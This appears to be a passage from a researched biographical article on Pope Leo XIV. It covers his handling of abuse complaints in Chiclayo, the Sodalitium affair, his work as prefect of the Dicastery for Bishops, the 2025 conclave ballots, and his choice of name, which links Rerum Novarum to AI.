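Prevost removed Vásquez from his parish, so the claim that he did nothing about him is wrong. The diocese must also have sent something to Rome, which could not otherwise have closed the case in 2023. The quality of the inquiry is harder to judge because the diocese has refused to release the documents. Gambaro's criticism deserves weight because he had read the file and was working for the Church. However, Conclave Watch reports that his later letter said the handling of the complaints had followed canon law.

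The evidence against Prevost is stronger on the restrictions he placed on Vásquez. In another recording, Gambaro describes the April 2022 decree as barring Vásquez from hearing confessions and from acting as parish priest of Eten, "and nothing more". In a July 2024 email to InfoVaticana, Prevost wrote that Vásquez had gone home "without publicly exercising his ministry". Prevost may have given him a stricter order orally, but that would not explain why he and Vásquez celebrated Mass together eleven months after the sisters' complaint. Tareen reports that the Vatican found Prevost had acted correctly in imposing preliminary restrictions, but that finding does not establish whether they were strict enough.

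The diocese's explanation about Yesquén is also weak. Illness may justify not putting a priest on trial, but a bishop can still question witnesses, look for other victims and restrict the priest's ministry. Prevost had known of the accusation since 2020.

Vásquez left the priesthood through a dispensation, which releases a priest from his obligations at his own request. The priest loses his ministry, as he would after a conviction, but without a trial or judgment. Only the pope can grant a dispensation, so Leo approved a request that ended a proceeding in which his own inquiry was under criticism. SNAP accuses Leo of doing so to avoid testifying. Conclave Watch's evidence shows the conflict of interest but not that motive, and a dispensation was also a quick way to remove Vásquez from the priesthood. Quispe objects that it leaves the facts unresolved.

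Leo has said that he believed the sisters from the beginning and feels very bad about the delay, which he partly blames on his transfer to Rome. He has also complained of "a lot of manipulation of the case", referring mainly to the sisters' former lawyer and the Sodalitium.

### The Sodalitium and the sisters' lawyer

Luis Fernando Figari founded the Sodalitium Christianae Vitae, an influential and very conservative society of laymen and priests, in Lima in 1971. The society acknowledged that its leaders had sexually abused 19 minors and 10 adults between 1975 and 2002, according to Deutsche Welle's *Papa León XIV se reúne con víctimas de "abusos" de Iglesia* (2026). It also had political protection. In March 2017, Keiko Fujimori's party voted as a bloc in Congress to prevent an inquiry into it, according to Crónica Viva's *El Papa León XIV se reunió con seis víctimas de abusos* (2026).

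As a bishop, Prevost met victims of the Sodalitium and pressed their case. He also headed the Peruvian bishops' commission for listening to abuse victims. After moving to Rome, he arranged for journalists who had investigated the society to meet Francis, who then ordered a Vatican investigation. In April 2024, while Prevost ran the department that handles bishops' resignations, Francis accepted the early resignation of José Antonio Eguren, an archbishop and member of the society. Francis expelled Figari and other leading members later that year and dissolved the society in April 2025. The National Catholic Reporter credits Prevost with a major role, but much of the evidence came from former members and journalists who had been exposing the abuse for years.

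Some of those former members see the accusations over Chiclayo as revenge. They mainly suspect Ricardo Coronado, a canon lawyer who began representing the sisters for free in May 2024, a month after Eguren resigned. He had studied with members of the Sodalitium in the 1980s and was still friendly with some. He had also been an Augustinian until 2001, when Prevost, as prior general, approved his request to leave the order. A source told the National Catholic Reporter that Prevost later led an investigation into Coronado for alleged sexual misconduct. The Vatican expelled Coronado from the priesthood in December 2024. He denies the misconduct and calls the story of a grudge "ridiculous".

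Coronado influenced the complaint. He told the sisters that Prevost should have given them a canon lawyer at the start, which canon law does not require. He then put them in touch with *Cuarto Poder*, a television program that in September 2024 accused Prevost of years of complicit silence. The program partly retracted this after Prevost's election, saying it had lacked information from the diocese. Quispe broke with Coronado that same month and now says he never meant to help the sisters.

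Allen (2025), in *Coverup allegations against Leo spun by defrocked priest*, goes too far in attributing the accusations to Coronado. Quispe had reported Yesquén four years before she met Coronado, and in her videos she had already criticized the diocese and said that Prevost knew the truth. Long after dismissing Coronado as her lawyer, she still says that Prevost failed to investigate. Coronado's connections make it plausible that the Sodalitium's friends spread the story, although nobody has proved that the society organized a campaign. Those connections are good reason to doubt what Coronado added, such as the claim about a canon lawyer, but they have no bearing on the 2022 decree or the lack of an inquiry into Yesquén.

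### The return to Peru in November 2026

Leo returned to Peru as pope on 11 November 2026, at the end of a twelve-day South American tour that had begun weeks after an operation for lung cancer. President Keiko Fujimori received him in Lima. Before he arrived, *Víctimas de violencia buscan ser escuchadas por León XIV* (Tosso, 2026) reported that relatives of people killed in the 2022 and 2023 protests and survivors of the Sodalitium wanted to see him.

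On 12 November he told Peru's bishops to answer abuse by clergy with truth, justice, forgiveness and reparation. Later that day he spent more than an hour with six survivors at the nuncio's residence, speaking to each individually. The Vatican said that clergy and Church institutions in Peru had abused them and that some had belonged to groups linked to the Sodalitium. One of the six, the Chilean journalist Camila Bustamante, told Quiñonez that she had about eight minutes with him (*León XIV se reunió con seis víctimas de abusos en Lima*, 2026).

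It is unclear whether any complainant from Chiclayo attended. The Vatican did not name the six, and *Chilean journalist and abuse survivor* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) identifies only Bustamante. The description does not rule out Quispe or her sisters, but there is no evidence that they were there.

Leo told reporters on the flight home that he could not listen to every victim in the world and that he meant the meeting as a gesture of closeness. Critics objected that it was private and left out most survivors. Crónica Viva quotes one critic who said he had spoken to Prevost at the Vatican in January 2025 and had seen no progress since. In May 2026 the Vatican opened an office in Lima to hear the Sodalitium's victims and set their compensation from the group's confiscated assets, but survivors are still waiting for that process to finish.

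## Prefect, cardinal and pope, 2023–2025

On 30 January 2023 Francis chose Prevost to replace the Canadian cardinal Marc Ouellet as prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for Bishops. Prevost started on 12 April with the rank of archbishop. He also became president of the Pontifical Commission for Latin America, a body within the dicastery that supports the Church there with advice and money. He held both posts for two years, until the cardinals elected him pope.

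### Choosing a bishop

Canon law allows the pope to appoint bishops freely, but in practice he depends on other people to find candidates. The American bishops' conference, the USCCB, describes how the search works in the United States, and the steps are much the same in most dioceses outside mission territories.

The bishops of a province, a group of neighboring dioceses, usually meet once a year to vote on priests who might make good bishops. Their archbishop sends the list to the nuncio. When a diocese needs a bishop, the nuncio asks for a report on its condition, consults other bishops and sends a questionnaire to 20 or 30 people who know each candidate. He then chooses three candidates and sends their names to Rome with a report of about 20 pages.

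The prefect has to approve the file before it goes further. According to Catholic News Service (2022), he can recommend directly to the pope that a bishop move to another diocese. If the candidate is a priest, the members of the dicastery, mostly cardinals and bishops from around the world, have to review the file and vote. They usually meet on two Thursdays a month and may support the nuncio's choice, prefer another name on his list or ask for a new list.

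The prefect presents the outcome to the pope at a private audience, usually on a Saturday, and the pope decides. These audiences are probably the prefect's best chance to influence an appointment, since he can explain the disagreements behind a vote and learn what the pope wants. But the nuncio has more say over which names reach Rome. Filippo Iannone, Prevost's successor as prefect, stressed in Catholic World Report's *Dicastery for Bishops prefect discusses selection of new bishops, challenges they face* that the assembly of members makes the most important decisions.

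### Prevost's work as prefect

Because the selection of bishops is confidential, outsiders cannot tell which bishops owe their appointment to Prevost. Under the rules reproduced in the Vatican's *Dicastery for Bishops*, the department he headed also trains new bishops, handles resignations and organizes the visits to Rome that bishops make about every five years. It can also send inspectors to a diocese whose bishop is governing badly and propose measures to the pope. In November 2023, Francis removed one of his most vocal critics, Bishop Joseph Strickland of Tyler, Texas, after such an inspection.

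Prevost described what he was looking for in a bishop in a May 2023 interview with Vatican News, part of which the Catholic blog The Deacon's Bench reprinted. First of all, a bishop had to be "Catholic", by which Prevost meant able to see beyond his own diocese. He should also listen, take advice and be psychologically and spiritually mature. Prevost also considered it fundamental that a bishop be a pastor close to his people, beginning with his priests. He warned bishops against living "separated in a palace" and against hiding behind "an idea of authority that no longer makes sense today".

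He also wanted nuncios to consult more lay people and members of religious orders. Catholic News Service's *Archbishop Prevost talks about choosing bishops for the church* reported that he thought it was hard for a man to become a real pastor to people who did not know him. As in his thesis on local priors, though, he wanted consultation rather than a democratic vote.

In October 2024 he again discussed how bishops are chosen, at a press briefing during the Synod on Synodality, a meeting of bishops and lay people in Rome. According to ACI Africa's *Prefect of Vatican Dicastery for Bishops Says “people of God” Should Be*, he said that a nuncio visiting a parish should talk to its groups as well as to the priest who receives him. The nuncio also had to look for serious unknown problems in a candidate's past. Prevost said that bishops were not "business administrators" but needed to be able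 to lead, because even a community with many good priests would make no progress without a leader.

It is unclear how much the search for bishops changed under Prevost. The rules that Francis issued in March 2022, a year before Prevost arrived, already required the dicastery to involve the people of a diocese "in appropriate ways". Prevost urged nuncios to take this seriously, but two years is a short time to change how dozens of embassies work.

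### From archbishop to cardinal bishop

Francis announced on 9 July 2023 that Prevost would be one of 21 new cardinals. Heads of his department are normally cardinals, but Prevost called it an "incredible surprise", according to *Cardinal-designate Prevost sees new role as a way to "walk together"* (Bordoni and Jones, 2023). He became a cardinal on 30 September. *Bishops must promote communion, unity with pope, new U.S. cardinal says* (Glatz, 2023) reported that he used the occasion to remind bishops of their duty to promote unity.

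Cardinals have three ranks: deacon, priest and bishop. Prevost began as a cardinal deacon, and on 6 February 2025 Francis raised him to cardinal bishop, with the title of Albano, a diocese near Rome. The promotion gave him precedence over most other cardinals but no extra vote in a conclave. He did not govern Albano, which has its own bishop.

Prevost's contacts mattered more to his election than his rank. In October 2023 Francis made him a member of seven other dicasteries, according to the Vatican, and Prevost accompanied him on five journeys in Europe. *A Missionary Shepherd* (Gisotti, 2025) notes that Luis Antonio Tagle, the Filipino cardinal who worked on evangelization, dealt closely with Prevost for two years as a fellow department head. The Dicastery for Bishops had 23 members who would vote in the conclave, about one elector in six. Religion News Service's *Two new books reveal secrets,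 alliances behind Pope Leo's election* reports that some of Prevost's earliest supporters came from this group, including Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago.

Many of the other cardinals did not know one another. Anabaptist World's *Inside the conclave* reports that they asked for name tags after their first day of meetings in 2025. A man whom even a sixth of them knew well therefore had an advantage. Even so, Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York has said that colleagues kept asking him who Prevost was, and that he did not really know him either.

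### Before the vote

Francis died on 21 April 2025. He had appointed about four-fifths of the 135 cardinals young enough to vote. Two stayed away because of illness, leaving 133, which USCCB's *Conclave* describes as the largest number of electors ever to vote. The winner needed a two-thirds majority, or 89 votes.

For two weeks the cardinals discussed the state of the Church in closed meetings, which those over 80 could also attend. Prevost spoke for about ten minutes. Cardinal Jozef De Kesel of Belgium told the National Catholic Reporter that he had heard in Prevost a man who wanted to continue Francis's work, and the Italian cardinal Giuseppe Versaldi remembered the speech as offering guidelines for governing the Church well. The speech did not decide anything by itself. Cardinal Oswald Gracias of India, who was due to speak next, missed most of it because he was preparing his own notes.

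The more direct conversations took place over dinner. The British ambassador and Cardinal Vincent Nichols hosted 14 cardinals from the Commonwealth, some of whom had worked with Prevost and were ready to support him. Others discussed his candidacy at the residence of the German cardinal Reinhard Marx. Several cardinals later denied any campaigning, which is true only if campaigning means a candidate asking for votes himself.

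### Four ballots

The most detailed account of the voting is *The Election of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), by Elisabetta Piqué and Gerard O'Connell, Vatican correspondents for *La Nación* and *America*. They interviewed many cardinals on the record, but their account of the votes relies partly on unnamed cardinals who had sworn to secrecy. Lamb points out in *How Pope Leo was elected* that they were also old friends of Francis, who had baptized their children.

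On the first ballot, on the evening of 7 May, more than 30 men received votes, but only three got between 20 and 30 each. Péter Erdő of Budapest, the conservatives' candidate, came first. The other two were Prevost and Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and the favorite in the press. If these figures are right, between 43 and 73 electors, or at least 32 percent, voted for someone else.

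On the second ballot, held on the morning of 8 May, Erdő lost support and Prevost gained most from it. On the third, Jean-Marc Aveline of Marseille was still in contention, but Prevost was close to the 89 votes he needed. Black smoke at 11:51 signalled that no pope had been elected. Cupich recalled that at lunch the direction was "probably unstoppable". Leo later said that he resigned himself to the outcome after the third ballot. He spent part of the break drafting what he might say from the balcony, according to the book extract in *America*.

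In the first vote of the afternoon, the tellers, the cardinals who count the votes, found 134 ballots from 133 electors. Carlos Osoro, the retired archbishop of Madrid, had accidentally put in two that were stuck together. Parolin, who was presiding, declared the vote void before anyone had read out a name, and the cardinals voted again. This time Prevost received 108 votes, about 81 percent and 19 more than he needed. Parolin came second, sharing the remaining 25 votes with the other candidates.

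### Where the accounts differ

Other reconstructions disagree mainly about Parolin. Sky News (2025) reported the day after the election that he led until lunchtime on 8 May, with 45 to 55 votes to Prevost's 34 to 44, then withdrew and endorsed Prevost. VOL.AT, an Austrian news site, reports that Prevost was already ahead of Parolin on the second ballot, and that Parolin and Aveline then signaled that their supporters should move to him. New Daily Compass, a conservative Catholic site, thinks that Erdő's voters supplied much of Prevost's increase, probably encouraged by the American cardinals Dolan, Raymond Burke and James Harvey.

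The Irish Post's *How the conclave voted in Pope Leo XIV*, which openly draws on rumor, puts Parolin first on the opening ballot with around 40 votes. It also has Prevost passing 89 votes on the third ballot and winning on a fourth, which cannot be right because 89 votes would have ended the election. The article gives Dolan a leading role in rallying support, which is hard to reconcile with Dolan's own story of getting to know Prevost over peanut butter at breakfast on 8 May.

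The final result is fairly certain. Désiré Tsarahazana, a cardinal from Madagascar, said publicly that Prevost had received more than 100 votes, which fits the book's 108. The book's account of the morning is also more convincing than Sky's, since both Cupich and Leo have described the outcome as nearly settled by lunch. The order on the first ballot is less certain, because nobody has published the tally, and unnamed cardinals can misremember numbers or have reasons to make one candidate look weaker.

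### Why the cardinals chose him

Cupich told the National Catholic Reporter that the cardinals wanted someone with pastoral experience who had lived on more than one continent and could get things done. Prevost fit this description unusually well, having run parishes and a diocese in Peru, led an order with members in about 50 countries and managed a Vatican department. Cupich said this after the vote and had supported Prevost early, so his list may partly describe the man the cardinals had already chosen. Still, Piqué and O'Connell found that more than 20 cardinals had settled on Prevost before the conclave, roughly the number who then voted for him on the first ballot.

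His main rivals each had weaknesses as candidates. Parolin had spent his career in diplomacy and had little experience of parish life. Conservatives also distrusted him over an agreement that gave the Chinese government a say in choosing bishops. Cardinal Beniamino Stella, an ally of Parolin, surprised the cardinals by attacking Francis's decision to let lay people hold governing posts. Tagle had pastoral warmth but a reputation as a weak administrator, and opponents circulated a video of him singing John Lennon's "Imagine". Erdő's support was well organized but narrow.

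These weaknesses explain why so many votes were available, but not why they went to Prevost rather than Aveline, another possible compromise. Prevost's advantage was that different groups could accept him for different reasons. Latin Americans saw him as one of their own, supporters of Francis expected continuity, and at least some conservatives thought he would govern in a more orderly way. Everyone else had only 25 votes between them at the end, so some of Erdő's original supporters had very probably switched to Prevost.

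Piqué and O'Connell also give weight to small events in the chapel. Erdő's voice weakened as he read out the names on the first ballot, and some cardinals thought he "looked very old", according to the National Catholic Reporter. The next morning a random draw gave Prevost the same task, and he stayed composed as he repeatedly read out his own name. This may have reassured a few undecided cardinals, but it cannot have caused his gains on the second ballot, because the cardinals had voted before he began to read. The voided vote delayed the result but did not change it.

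The authors believe that Francis wanted Prevost to succeed him. Francis certainly made Prevost's candidacy possible by bringing him to Rome and promoting him. But Francis had also made Parolin and Tagle cardinal bishops, so that rank alone does not show that he preferred Prevost. Piqué herself reported before the conclave that Francis did not want Parolin, and she says the article changed the minds of several Latin American cardinals. She may be right, but she is assessing the influence of her own work.

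Most observers had assumed that the cardinals would not elect an American because the United States already had so much military, economic and cultural power. Prevost's brother John told reporters after the election that Prevost had also dismissed the idea of an American pope. On the day he won, he was not among the seven leading names on the prediction market Polymarket. His years in Peru and his Peruvian citizenship weakened the objection, and colleagues called him "the least American of the Americans". The Italian journalist Massimo Franco adds that decades of American donations had made it harder for Rome to treat the Church in the United States as marginal. This may have made an American pope easier to imagine, but it does not explain why the cardinals chose a friar who had spent so much of his career elsewhere.

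### The name Leo

When Parolin asked what name he would take, Prevost answered "Leone", the Italian for Leo. He explained the choice to the cardinals on 10 May 2025, in an address published in the Holy See Press Office's *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025). He first asked them to renew their commitment to the path the Church had followed since the Second Vatican Council, as Francis had set it out in 2013. He said he had chosen the name because he felt called to continue on that path. He had several reasons, but the main one was Leo XIII's encyclical, or papal letter, *Rerum Novarum*.

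Leo XIII published Rerum Novarum in 1891, when industrialization had drawn many people into badly paid and dangerous work. He defended private property against socialism but also argued that employers owed workers a living wage, that workers could form associations and that the state should protect them. Crux notes that Catholics widely regard the letter as the foundation of the Church's modern social teaching.

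Leo XIV said that the Church now offered this teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". He chose his name mainly because of Leo XIII's response to industrial society, and he named AI as a reason why that response matters again. A video in Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo* is titled "A.I. inspired name choice", which is true but too narrow.

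Prevost seems to have made no widely known statement on AI before his election. The closest is his 2023 advice to bishops to use social media wisely, which Catholic News Agency's *Vatican’s new bishops’ prefect shares his ‘portrait of a bishop’* (2023) reported. But he had good reason to know the subject, because he was a member of the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education, which published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence, in January 2025. It is unknown whether he contributed to the note.

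Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. It has five chapters and 245 points (LaPresse, 2026). At its launch ten days later, he compared his task to Leo XIII's and said that AI needed to be "disarmed", meaning that people should stop using it to dominate, exclude and kill (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).
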